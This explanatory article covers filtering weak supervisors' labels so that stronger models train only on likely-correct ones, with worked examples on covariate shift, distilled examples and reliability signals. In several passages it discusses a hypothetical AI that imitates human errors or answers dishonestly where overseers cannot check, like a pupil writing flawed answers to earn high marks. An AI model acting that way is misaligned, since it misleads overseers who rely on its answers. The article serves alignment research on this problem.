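# Training only on labels the supervisor is known to get right

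## Supervisors who are right on easy problems and wrong on hard ones

Many machine-learning models learn by example. A developer collects problems, attaches an answer (a label) to each, and adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. If some labels are wrong, the developer can train on reliable labels only, by trying to work out which ones are probably right and leaving out the rest. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked on versions of this method since at least the 1990s. It now also interests people in AI safety, because models take on problems whose answers few people can check.

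The supervisor is the person, group, or weaker model that supplies the labels. The student is the model that learns from them, and it is often more capable than the supervisor. The true rule is the function that gives the correct answer to each problem, while the supervisor's rule gives the answer the supervisor would give, right or wrong. For example, if a teacher marks arithmetic perfectly but makes mistakes on long proofs, the teacher's rule agrees with the true rule on arithmetic but differs from it on long proofs.

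*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code followed the user's intentions or was safe to run, so their labels for it would be poor, even if their labels for short programs were excellent.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 yes/no problems, the supervisor labels 95% of the easy problems correctly and 60% of the hard ones, where random guessing would get 50%.

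| | Problems | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Hard | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |

The supervisor labels 88% of all the problems correctly, but the hard problems, which are a fifth of the pool, account for two-thirds of its wrong labels.

A student that has learned the true rule matches 880 of the 1,000 labels, and the training procedure counts its other 120 answers as mistakes, even though they are correct. A student that has learned the supervisor's rule matches all 1,000, so training on the whole pool favours the supervisor's rule. On a fresh batch of hard problems, the student with the supervisor's rule would get about 60% right, while the student with the true rule would get all of them right.

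### How the same labels can teach either rule

Whether real students imitate their supervisors is less clear than that arithmetic suggests. In *weak to strong*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI describes the worry in terms of loss, the measure of error that training reduces: a model could in principle reach a lower loss by modelling the supervisors' inaccuracies as well as the task. But a large language model has already learned to predict huge amounts of text during pretraining, and Burns and colleagues argued that a model able to write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether code does what the user wanted. The labels then only have to draw out an ability the student already has.

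"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested this by fine-tuning (further training) large models on labels produced by smaller ones. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically closed about half the gap between that supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. So the student neither fully copied the supervisor's errors nor fully learned to answer correctly.

In many cases, students agreed with their supervisors on a larger share of problems than the supervisors got right, which is only possible if the students copied some errors. In the pool, a student with the true rule agrees with the supervisor on 88% of problems, so a student that agrees on 94% must have copied at least 60 of the 120 wrong labels. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it finished its first pass through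 the data.

Yet larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warned against relying on it. Their students had never trained specifically to predict small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, and human errors may be much easier for them to reproduce.

The kind of error also matters. In a synthetic test, Burns and colleagues compared errors that the student could reproduce exactly with errors scattered at random, and their results suggested that students are more accurate on the true labels when the errors are harder to imitate. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows mathematically that, under squared error, a linear student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, the supervisors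 have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

A developer can't always tell from more unlabelled problems whether a student will be more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai constructed two worlds in which all the unlabelled evidence is identical. Training on the same supervisor's labels yields a student whose squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other. Telling the two worlds apart requires some correct labels. Their proofs don't cover fine-tuning a whole language model, so the result doesn't predict how any particular system will perform, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on accuracy figures alone.

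The effect of the pool's 80 wrong labels on hard problems depends a good deal on why the supervisor got them wrong. If the supervisor errs at random, the correct answer is still in the majority at 60% accuracy, and a student that sees enough similar problems can average out the errors. If the supervisor gets one kind of hard problem wrong every time, averaging doesn't help, because the student sees only wrong answers to it. Burns and colleagues described doing well on easy examples and poorly on hard ones as a natural type of systematic error.

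### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statistics has terms for the ways training can differ from use. If x is a problem and y is its label, then p(x) is how often each problem turns up, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given problem. When every yes/no problem has one correct answer, p(y|x) under the true rule is 1 for that answer and 0 for the other.

Covariate shift means that the mix of problems changes while the correct answer to each stays the same ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input):

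p_train(x) ≠ p_use(x), but p_train(y|x) = p_use(y|x).

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, illustrate it with a survey about whether a city is overpopulated. An interviewer who stands on the main square mostly meets people from the crowded centre and hears "yes" too often. Going door to door would give a different result because it would reach a different mix of residents, even though nobody's opinion depends on where the interview happens.

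Concept shift means that the rule linking problems to labels changes. In its pure form the mix stays as it was:

p_train(x) = p_use(x), but p_train(y|x) ≠ p_use(y|x).

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates distribution shift with the names of soft drinks. Americans in different regions use different names for the same drink, so a model that learned the names in one region will mislabel drinks in another.

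Concept shift is much harder to repair than covariate shift. Under covariate shift, a developer can compare the training problems with unlabelled problems from the setting of use and give more weight to the under-represented ones. Unlabelled problems are not enough under concept shift. In the textbook chapter's example, all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats", but the photographs stay the same, so nothing in them would reveal the change. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled data from the setting of use, which the supervisor cannot reliably provide for hard problems.

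Covariate shift can still ruin a classifier. The same chapter describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It collected blood from patients with the disease and, for comparison, from healthy university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, diet or hormone levels, without learning anything about the disease. The authors judged that the usual corrections would probably not have fixed this.

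A student that trains on all 1,000 labels faces concept shift even within the pool, because the labels follow the supervisor's rule, users want the true rule, and the two rules differ on 120 problems. If the problems in use are also harder than those in the pool, the mix of problems changes too. Kouw and Loog call such combined shifts the most difficult setting and say that learning will often not be possible at all.

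*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a related failure it calls "supervision drift", in which the link between inputs and imperfect labels changes from one setting to the next. In its tests on gene-activity data, models trained on an early time point did worse on later ones than always guessing the average would have. The supervisor in the pool differs in that its rule is fixed but is further from the truth on harder problems. In both situations, a good score against the supervisor's labels in the training setting is weak evidence about performance elsewhere.

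### The proposal and where it comes from

Under the proposal, a developer estimates how likely each label is to be correct and keeps only the problems whose labels are almost certainly right. The student trains on these problems and then has to apply the rule it learns to harder ones. The hope is that this removes the concept shift and leaves only covariate shift.

Research on label noise, or learning from partly wrong labels, had the main parts of this approach by 2017. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) collects "distilled examples", whose labels match those the best possible classifier would give. It then treats the remaining mismatch between these examples and the full set of problems as covariate shift. Its guarantees assume that no problem is certain to be labeled wrong, so they do not directly apply to systematic errors,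 such as when a supervisor always falls for the same trick question.

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano (2021) described much the same plan for AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He said the idea was not new. He imagined an AI system that makes money for its owner and also answers questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the owner's account. The developer trains the system only on questions that people can answer reliably. The uncertainty is whether the system will then also answer honestly when nobody can check.

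Christiano saw two policies the system might naturally learn. One is to answer honestly to the best of its ability, which corresponds to the true rule. The other is to predict how a person would answer, which is the supervisor's rule. Both do well on questions that people answer correctly, and they differ only on questions that people get wrong or cannot answer.

Christiano gave two reasons why training might favour the wrong policy. First, if the labels contain predictable errors, a system that anticipates them can get a lower loss than one that answers honestly. Second, a system that already predicts people for its main task can use the same machinery to answer questions, whereas answering honestly may require it to learn a new way to translate its knowledge into ordinary language. Removing wrong labels addresses only the first problem. Even with a perfectly clean training set, which policy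 the student learns depends on which is easier for it to learn.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues trained students only on easy problems with correct labels. They called this "a classic covariate shift problem" and placed their main experiments closer to concept shift and noisy labels. They thought it unclear which set-up would be more relevant to future systems. Cost is another reason to train on easy problems. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase and colleagues (2024) pointed out that correct labels for graduate-level science are slow and expensive to collect, while school-level questions are cheaper to label accurately.

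Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists this idea under easy-to-hard generalization. The approach is to train a model only on easy tasks for which people can confidently produce high-quality labels, then test it on difficult ones. Anthropic expects this to be especially useful when labels on hard tasks would be systematically wrong, because a model trained on those labels would have an incentive to copy the errors. It compares the model to a clever pupil who is tested by a less intelligent teacher and learns to write answers that earn high marks, even though the pupil knows they are flawed.

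Correct labels can also fit rules that are neither the true rule nor the supervisor's. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on data where some feature other than truth, such as whether a character in the prompt agreed with an answer, was more salient to the model. No method it tested worked reliably on this data, including one trained on easy, correctly labelled comparisons of numbers.

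These accounts differ over what a developer should select. Burns and colleagues and Anthropic select easy problems, while Christiano selects questions that people answer reliably, and the two choices can produce quite different training sets. In the pool, keeping only the easy problems, and all of them, would include 40 wrong labels and discard 120 correct ones on hard problems. If a developer could select purely by correctness, they would keep 880 problems, 120 of them hard.

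## Why a perfect filter leaves only covariate shift

A filter keeps the labels a developer considers reliable and drops the rest. The labelled problems that pass it form the retained set. A perfect filter would keep every correct label and drop every wrong one. In the pool of 1,000 problems, it would keep the 880 with correct labels, so its coverage (the share of all problems it keeps) would be 88% and its purity (the share of kept labels that are correct) would be 100%. Real filters fall short of this, but the perfect case makes it easiest to see why filtering should help.

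### The derivation

Let f(x) be the correct answer to problem x, let ỹ be the supervisor's label for it, and let S = 1 mean that the filter keeps the problem. Assume for now that each problem has exactly one correct answer. A perfect filter gives S = 1 only when ỹ = f(x). So if a problem has any chance of appearing in the retained set, meaning that p(x | S=1) is above zero, its label there is certain to be correct:

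p(ỹ = f(x) | x, S=1) = 1.

In use, the correct answer to the same problem is also f(x) with probability 1. The rule linking problems to labels is therefore the same in training and in use, so there is no concept shift.

The mix of problems does change. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, gives the new mix:

p(x | S=1) = p(x) × p(S=1 | x) / p(S=1).

The term p(S=1 | x) is the chance that the filter keeps the label for x. For a perfect filter, this is the supervisor's accuracy on x, so problems the supervisor labels accurately make up a larger share of the retained set than of the pool.

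| | In the pool | Kept by a perfect filter | Share of the pool | Share of the retained set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 760 | 80% | 86.4% |
| Hard | 200 | 120 | 20% | 13.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 100% | 100% |

For the hard problems, the formula gives 0.20 × 0.60 / 0.88, or 13.6%. The real change is probably larger than this, because the mix of hard problems also changes. The 120 that remain are those the supervisor got right, and they may well be the easier ones. If the supervisor always falls for a certain kind of trick question, the retained set will contain no examples of it.

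The derivation requires every retained label to be correct, but the filter doesn't have to retain every correct label. If it kept only 500 of the 880 correct labels, every problem in the retained set would still have the right answer, although the mix of problems might be distorted further. If it let in some wrong labels, the conditional probability above would fall below 1 for some problems, and part of the concept shift would return.

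Filtering also stops training from penalising the true rule. The true rule and the supervisor's rule both match all 880 retained labels, so training penalises neither. Christiano's worry about which rule is easier to learn therefore remains.

### Filtering by region and filtering by label

A region filter selects examples based on the problem alone. It might keep all arithmetic and drop all long proofs, whatever the supervisor answered. A label filter also uses the answer, so it can keep one proof and drop another of the same kind.

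Statisticians draw a similar line when they study selection bias, which arises when some cases are more likely than others to enter a dataset. In medical data, for example, researchers often leave out patients whose outcomes they never learned. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) writes the milder case as

P(S | x, y) = P(S | x),

which means that selection depends on a patient's recorded features x and, once those are fixed, not on the outcome y. Statisticians call the left-out outcomes "missing at random", a confusing name for something that can depend heavily on x. If selection still depends on y after x is fixed, the outcomes are "missing not at random", the harder case that *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) tries to handle. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), which deals with biased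 data on Japanese employment, treats the covariate shift assumption as equivalent to "missing at random".

A region filter meets this condition by construction. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates a soft version called "select easy". An example is more likely to enter the data the further its features lie from the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one answer to the other. Selection doesn't use the label, so the mix of examples changes but the outcome probabilities for any given x stay the same.

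But a region filter keeps every label in the region it selects, including the wrong ones, so it reaches 100% purity only if the developer can find a region where the supervisor makes no mistakes. The easy problems in the pool don't qualify, since the supervisor mislabels 40 of them. Suppose that all 40 errors fall among 100 easy word problems. A region filter could then drop those word problems along with the hard problems and keep 700 correct labels. Like the perfect label filter, it would leave only covariate shift, but the shift would be more severe, because the share of hard problems would fall to zero instead of to 13.6%.

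A perfect label filter leaves only covariate shift, even though it selects on labels, because every problem in the pool has one correct answer. Fixing x therefore fixes y, and selection cannot depend on y except through x. Filtering on labels and filtering on inputs can differ when the correct answer is itself uncertain.

### When the correct answer is uncertain

If 100 patients have scans that look identical and 70 of them have a disease, the best prediction from the scan alone is a 70% chance of disease. A region filter keeps or drops such scans without regard to the diagnosis, so the proportion with the disease among those it keeps stays at 70%, apart from random variation.

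If a label filter keeps only labels that match the more likely answer, the proportion of "disease" labels rises from 70% to 100%. A filter that compares each label with the patient's actual diagnosis has a weaker effect. If the supervisor labels 70% of these scans "disease" but can't tell which patients are ill, then out of every 100 patients it will on average be right about 49 with the disease and 9 without. Of those 58 retained labels, 84% are "disease".

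Both label filters have moved p(y | x) towards certainty. By the definitions in the previous section, this is a concept shift as well as a covariate shift, even though the second filter keeps only correct labels.

For a developer who only wants the fewest mistakes, the sharpening is harmless as long as the most likely answer stays the same. The best guess for these scans is "disease" whether its probability is 70%, 84% or 100%. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves more generally that if a change in the labels preserves the most likely label for every x, a classifier is the best possible on the altered data exactly when it is the best possible on the original data.

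A filter that checks labels against actual diagnoses can break that condition, so when answers are uncertain, perfect purity alone doesn't protect the student. Of 100 such patients, 70 are ill. If the supervisor is reluctant to diagnose the disease and says "disease" for only 20% of the scans, it will on average be right about 14 patients with the disease and 24 without. Only 37% of the retained labels then say "disease", so the best guess on the retained set is "healthy", even though every label in it is correct and most such patients are ill.

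Changed probabilities harm other uses even when the best guess stays the same. A student that learns from fully sharpened labels will be nearly certain about scans that deserve 70% confidence, so a hospital that operates only above 80% would operate on the wrong patients. Rankings can also get worse. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, studied shifts that change both the mix and p(y | x) but keep cases in the same order from least to most likely positive. Scott showed that, under some further conditions, a learner can still find the classifier that catches the most positives while flagging no more than a fixed share of cases.

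The milder sharpening can preserve that order. If the supervisor says "disease" as often as the disease occurs for each kind of scan, a 60% chance becomes 69% and a 70% chance becomes 84%. Full sharpening turns both into 100%, so a clinic with few beds can no longer tell from the retained labels which patients to see first.

### Distilled examples

The closest formal precedent for the perfect filter is work by Cheng and colleagues, first posted in 2017 and published in 2020. It covers yes/no problems whose answers may be uncertain. Let η(x) be the true probability that the answer to x is positive. The best possible classifier, called Bayes optimal, answers "positive" when η(x) is above one half and "negative" when it is below. An example (x, y) is distilled if y is the answer this classifier gives to x.

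A distilled label can be wrong for an individual case. In the scan example, the distilled label is "disease" for all 100 patients, including the 30 who are healthy. Aiming for the best label instead of the correct one also makes distillation feasible. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* that the correct label of an uncertain case is a random draw that nobody can recover from noisy data, whereas the best label is fixed by x and can sometimes be recovered.

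The first theorem is about what a student could learn from such examples. Its condition involves the support of a dataset, which is the set of problems that have a non-zero chance of appearing in it.

**Theorem 1.** If the distilled examples and the target data have the same support, the best possible classifier for the distilled examples is also the best possible one for the target data.

At any x in the distilled set, every label is the best answer to x, so a classifier that minimises mistakes there must give that answer. Because the distilled set and the target data have equal support, this holds for every problem the target data can contain. If some problems were absent from the distilled set, a classifier could answer them in any way without making more mistakes in training.

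Theorem 1 describes the best classifier in principle. Cheng and colleagues also bound how far a student trained on m distilled examples can fall short of it. If the student's family of possible rules contains the best one, and the loss on any example lies between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ its excess loss is at most

2R + 2b √(ln(1/δ) / 2m),

where R measures how flexible the family of rules is. With b = 1, 95% confidence and 880 examples, the second term comes to about 0.08, and a hundred times as many examples would cut it to about 0.008. The bound measures loss on the distilled mix of problems, though, so it gives no direct assurance about a harder mix.

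The second theorem shows how to find distilled examples without knowing the correct labels. The noisy probability η̃(x) is the chance that the supervisor labels x "positive". The error rate ρ₋(x) is the chance that the supervisor labels x "positive" when the truth is negative, and ρ₊(x) is the chance of the opposite mistake. The maximums of these error rates over all x are ρ₋max and ρ₊max.

**Theorem 2 (with one bound for all x).** The best label for x is "positive" if η̃(x) > (1 + ρ₋max)/2 and "negative" if η̃(x) < (1 − ρ₊max)/2.

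To see why, split the "positive" labels into those the supervisor gives to true positives and those it gives to true negatives:

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x)) η(x) + ρ₋(x) (1 − η(x)) ≤ η(x) + ρ₋(x) (1 − η(x)).

Suppose that "positive" is not the better answer, so η(x) is at most one half. The right-hand side rises with η(x), so it can't exceed its value at one half, which is (1 + ρ₋(x))/2. If the noisy probability is above (1 + ρ₋max)/2, then "positive" must be the better answer. The same argument works for "negative" with the labels swapped.

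If the supervisor mislabels at most 30% of negatives, the threshold is (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. Suppose 100 cases have the same x and are split evenly between positives and negatives. The supervisor can give at most 65 "positive" labels, by labeling all 50 positives correctly and 15 of the 50 negatives wrongly. More than 65 would therefore mean that most of the cases are truly positive. A simple majority of "positive" labels isn't enough, because with 40 positives and 60 negatives, the supervisor could give 40 + 18 = 58 "positive" labels even though "negative" is the better answer. Yang and colleagues use the same threshold for problems with more than two possible answers.

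In practice, this procedure is a region filter with relabelling. It selects on x, through the noisy probability, then gives every selected example the best label, overwriting the supervisor's answer where the two differ. Suppose that the supervisor errs at random on 5% of the easy problems in the pool and 40% of the hard ones, and that the developer knows no error rate exceeds 40%. The thresholds are then 0.7 and 0.3. An easy problem whose answer is "positive" has a noisy probability of 0.95 and passes, while a hard one has 0.6 and does not. If the developer somehow knew these probabilities exactly, the procedure would keep all 800 easy problems and correct the 40 wrong labels among them, but keep no hard problems.

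The thresholds are that strict because the theorem allows for uncertain answers. A developer who also knew that every problem had one correct answer could label a problem "positive" whenever the noisy probability exceeded 0.4, because the supervisor labels a true negative "positive" at most 40% of the time. This would also recover the hard problems.

### The assumptions behind the argument

The perfect filter requires someone to know which labels are correct, and a developer who knew that for every problem would hardly need the supervisor. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) proved that, in the worst case, the error of any method that learns only from noisy labels has a lower bound proportional to the average rate of wrong labels. They conclude that learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions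 about the data. Any real filter therefore needs outside information or assumptions, and it will let some wrong labels through.

Theorem 2 replaces the answer key with the noisy probability of each problem and a limit on the supervisor's error rates. Developers have to estimate the noisy probability, usually by training a model on the noisy labels, and an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold can produce a wrong label. Cheng and colleagues concede that people seldom know the limits on the error rates in real tasks. They proved that the noisy probability η̃(x) is an upper limit on ρ₋(x), but that limit is useless alone because η̃(x) would have to exceed (1 + η̃(x))/2, which is impossible for a probability. They instead average the noisy probabilities of the most similar examples and use the result as an approximate limit. This method did well in their tests but lacks the theorem's guarantee.

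The error rates must also stay below 1 on every problem, a condition that systematic errors break. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) object in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this condition is a poor fit when the supervisor is a weaker model. Such a model gives a fixed answer to each problem, so its error rate on each problem is either 0 or 1. If the highest error rate is 1, the thresholds in Theorem 2 become 1 and 0. No noisy probability lies above 1 or below 0, so the filter keeps nothing.

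The supports must also match, and Cheng and colleagues point out that their own filter breaks this condition because it never selects problems whose noisy probability lies between the two thresholds. Training on the automatically selected examples alone therefore isn't guaranteed to reach the best classifier, even with unlimited data, so they add a few expert labels to fill the gap. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) allows a small, clean dataset to have a different mix of problems from a large, noisy one, but still assumes that the two have the same support and the same rules linking problems to labels.

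Lang and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a supervisor answers some problems and abstains on the rest. The answered and unanswered problems don't overlap at all, so giving some training examples more weight can't correct the shift. Scott cites earlier work by Ben-David and Urner, who argued that a learner can fail under covariate shift even when the two mixes have the same support and no problem is vastly more common in one than in the other.

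To treat their distilled examples as a case of covariate shift, Cheng and colleagues also assume that p(y | x) is the same in the distilled and target data. Sharpening violates this assumption when answers are uncertain, and they acknowledge in the published paper that it may fail in certain cases. They still think the change in p(x) matters more, because the change in p(y | x) does not alter the best classifier.

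### Wrong labels become missing labels

The filter removes the 120 wrong labels from the pool and leaves those problems unlabeled. The supervisor's rule is as wrong on them as before, and the developer still doesn't have the right answers.

Many later methods keep the discarded problems but drop their labels. *SemiNLL* (2020), for instance, sorts each small batch of training examples into clean and noisy sets, then trains on the clean set with its labels and the noisy set without them. Unlabelled problems at least show the developer what kinds of question exist, and they don't teach the student wrong answers.

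Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) quantify this exchange in *Label Noise*. They compare the most likely noisy label with the most likely true label for each problem x. A learner can still find the right answer from noisy labels where the two agree, although more slowly if the noise is heavy, but where they differ, more data only leads it more firmly to the wrong answer. If they differ on a fraction ε of problems, ordinary training on all the labels can have an excess error of about ε even with unlimited data. A learner that knew exactly which problems these were could train on the others and guess at random on these. With K possible answers, its excess error would be (1 − 1/K)ε.

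Suppose all the supervisor's errors in the pool are systematic, so ε is 12%. With two possible answers, identifying the bad problems and guessing at random on them cuts the error from 12% to 6%. With ten possible answers, the error only falls to 10.8%, because a random guess is right only one time in ten.

Zhu and colleagues regard knowing the bad region as unrealistic, and their theory favours the simplest approach, training on everything and ignoring the noise. They proved that no method using only the noisy labels can do much better in the worst case, which is a serious argument against putting much effort into filtering. But in that worst case, the answers to well-labelled problems give no information about the answers to badly labelled ones. The proposal relies on a student being able to learn something from the 880 well-labelled problems that also applies to the 120 badly labelled ones.

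## Signals that a label is correct

A developer without an answer key can only estimate which labels are right. A filter gives each label a reliability score, meant to be higher for labels that are more likely to be correct, and keeps the labels that reach a chosen threshold. Researchers have built these scores from the supervisor's confidence, repeated or independent answers, the difficulty of the problem, automatic checks, and separate models trained to spot mistakes.

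### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold usually increases purity (the share of kept labels that are correct) but reduces coverage (the share of the pool that the filter keeps). Suppose a score between 0 and 1 separates the pool's 880 correct labels from its 120 wrong ones fairly well.

| Lowest score kept | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
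| 0 | 880 | 120 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 830 | 70 | 90% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 720 | 30 | 75% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 490 | 10 | 50% | 98% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removes 20 wrong labels but also 230 correct ones. A developer with millions of problems might accept that loss, while one with a few hundred probably wouldn't.

The AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of how well a score separates correct labels from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score in the table has an AUC of about 0.84, if labels in the same band count as ties.

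Purity also depends on the fraction of labels that were right before filtering, so the AUC alone doesn't determine it. If the supervisor were right on only half the problems and the score separated its labels equally well, the 0.9 threshold would give a purity of 87% instead of 98%.

A score can rank labels by how likely they are to be correct without being calibrated. In a calibrated score, labels scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If a supervisor's confidence is always 20 points too high, the ranking is still right, but the developer can't tell from the scores what fraction of the labels are correct and needs some known correct labels to measure it.

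### The supervisor's confidence

The easiest signal to collect is the supervisor's stated confidence. The developer asks for a percentage with each answer and uses that percentage as the score. This works for people as well as models.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103 and the one human volunteer scored 0.105, but five of the 15 models scored worse than the guessing baseline. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer, so moving a threshold between those values would barely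 change which answers passed.

Stated confidence can be much less reliable in small models, which researchers often use as weak supervisors. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that nearly always state close to maximum confidence, whether right or wrong. In the models that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) examined, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy.

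A developer can compute a language model's confidence instead of asking the model to state it. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, and the developer can average the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer. In another version, P(True), the developer shows the model its own answer and reads the probability it gives to the word "True". In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, token probabilities were 25 to 60 points lower than stated confidence on the same questions, and so less overconfident.

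Signals of correctness can favor wrong labels. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with and without step-by-step reasoning. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a more probable answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. A developer who tested answer probability as a signal in one mode and used it to select labels in the other would keep the labels more likely to be wrong.

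### Repeated answers and entropy

A developer can also put the same question to the supervisor several times and see whether the answer changes. The simplest score is the share of answers that match the most common one. Entropy takes account of the whole spread:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers that give answer k. It is zero if every answer is the same and grows as they scatter. Five answers of 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 2% to one question have shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and an entropy of about 1.05. Low entropy is the sign of a reliable label, so the filter keeps problems below a threshold instead of above it.

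A developer can also compute entropy from a single answer, using the model's next-token probabilities instead of repeated answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that this entropy separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) was an early test of such scores in weak-to-strong training. Guo and Yang asked a weak model several versions of each question, reordering the options in multiple-choice questions and using GPT-4o to reword maths problems. Their first method kept the half of the questions whose answers had the lowest entropy. Their second kept every question but gave common answers more weight in training. An answer with share p received a weight proportional to e^(p/0.2), so in the example above each "10%" would count about 2.7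 times as much as the "2%".

Guo and Yang tried four pairs of models on four datasets: HellaSwag (everyday common sense), MMLU (school and professional subjects), the commonsense part of ETHICS (moral judgements) and GSM8K (grade-school maths). The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a Llama3-8B student with a Llama2-7B supervisor.

| | Supervisor | Student, unfiltered labels | Student, entropy filter | Student, reweighting | Student, correct labels |
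|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 80.1 | 78.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| MMLU | 40.4 | 44.8 | 47.6 | 50.5 | 60.9 |
| ETHICS | 79.0 | 60.5 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 86.5 |
| GSM8K | 5.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

Repeated questioning also produced more training examples, which might have helped by itself. When the researchers cut the filtered data to the size of the original dataset, this student still scored 84.1% on HellaSwag and 80.4% on ETHICS, so most of the gain on those two benchmarks did not come from the extra examples.

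The full versions of both methods beat unfiltered training in 14 of the 16 combinations of models and datasets. The clearest failure was on MMLU, where a Mistral-7B student's accuracy fell from 50.9% to 45.8% with the entropy filter. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B with a Mistral-7B supervisor improved from 9.2% to 10.5% but stayed below the supervisor's 11.6%.

Guo and Yang suggest that the methods would also work for human labellers, because they need only answers, not a model's internals. However, they tested only models, and they acknowledge that people's biases and differing expertise may cause problems. A person who remembers an earlier answer may also simply repeat it.

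Models can repeat the same mistake across many answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question in a run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Keeping only those answers as labels would have raised the share of correct labels from 48% to 52%. The same filter would have worked better for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was prompted to reason step by step, keeping 59% of cases and raising the share of correct labels from 58% to 72%.

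Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer fell from 50% to 29%. The sample is small and the margins of error overlap, but the result suggests that changing the order of the options, as Guo and Yang did, is a better test than repeating the same prompt.

Ding also compared several signals on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance.

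Reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Althoubi found that two wrong answers to the same problem from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. Reasoning also made wrong answers less common, and the two effects roughly cancelled out for majority voting.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) looked for a way to predict, with little computation, which hard science questions majority voting would hurt accuracy on. Neither agreement among a few answers nor token entropy predicted this. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, sampling more answers makes the wrong one more likely to win the vote.

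### Agreement between labellers

A second labeller may catch mistakes that the first one repeats. Suppose that another supervisor labels the pool with the same accuracy as the first, 95% on easy problems and 60% on hard ones, and that its errors are independent. A filter that keeps only labels on which the two agree would on average retain:

| | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 722 | 2 |
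| Hard | 72 | 32 |
| All | 794 | 34 |

Coverage is 83% and purity is 96%, but almost all the wrong labels that pass the filter are on hard problems, where purity is only 69%. If the second supervisor instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the filter keeps all 1,000 labels and purity stays at 88%.

Real labellers tend to fall somewhere between these cases. Ding found 15 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered wrongly, and the two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. About five matches would be expected from the models' preferences for certain answer letters alone. More elaborate methods estimate each labeller's accuracy from the pattern of agreements and give more weight to the more accurate labellers, but Li and Cai point out that these methods also assume errors are independent given the true answer.

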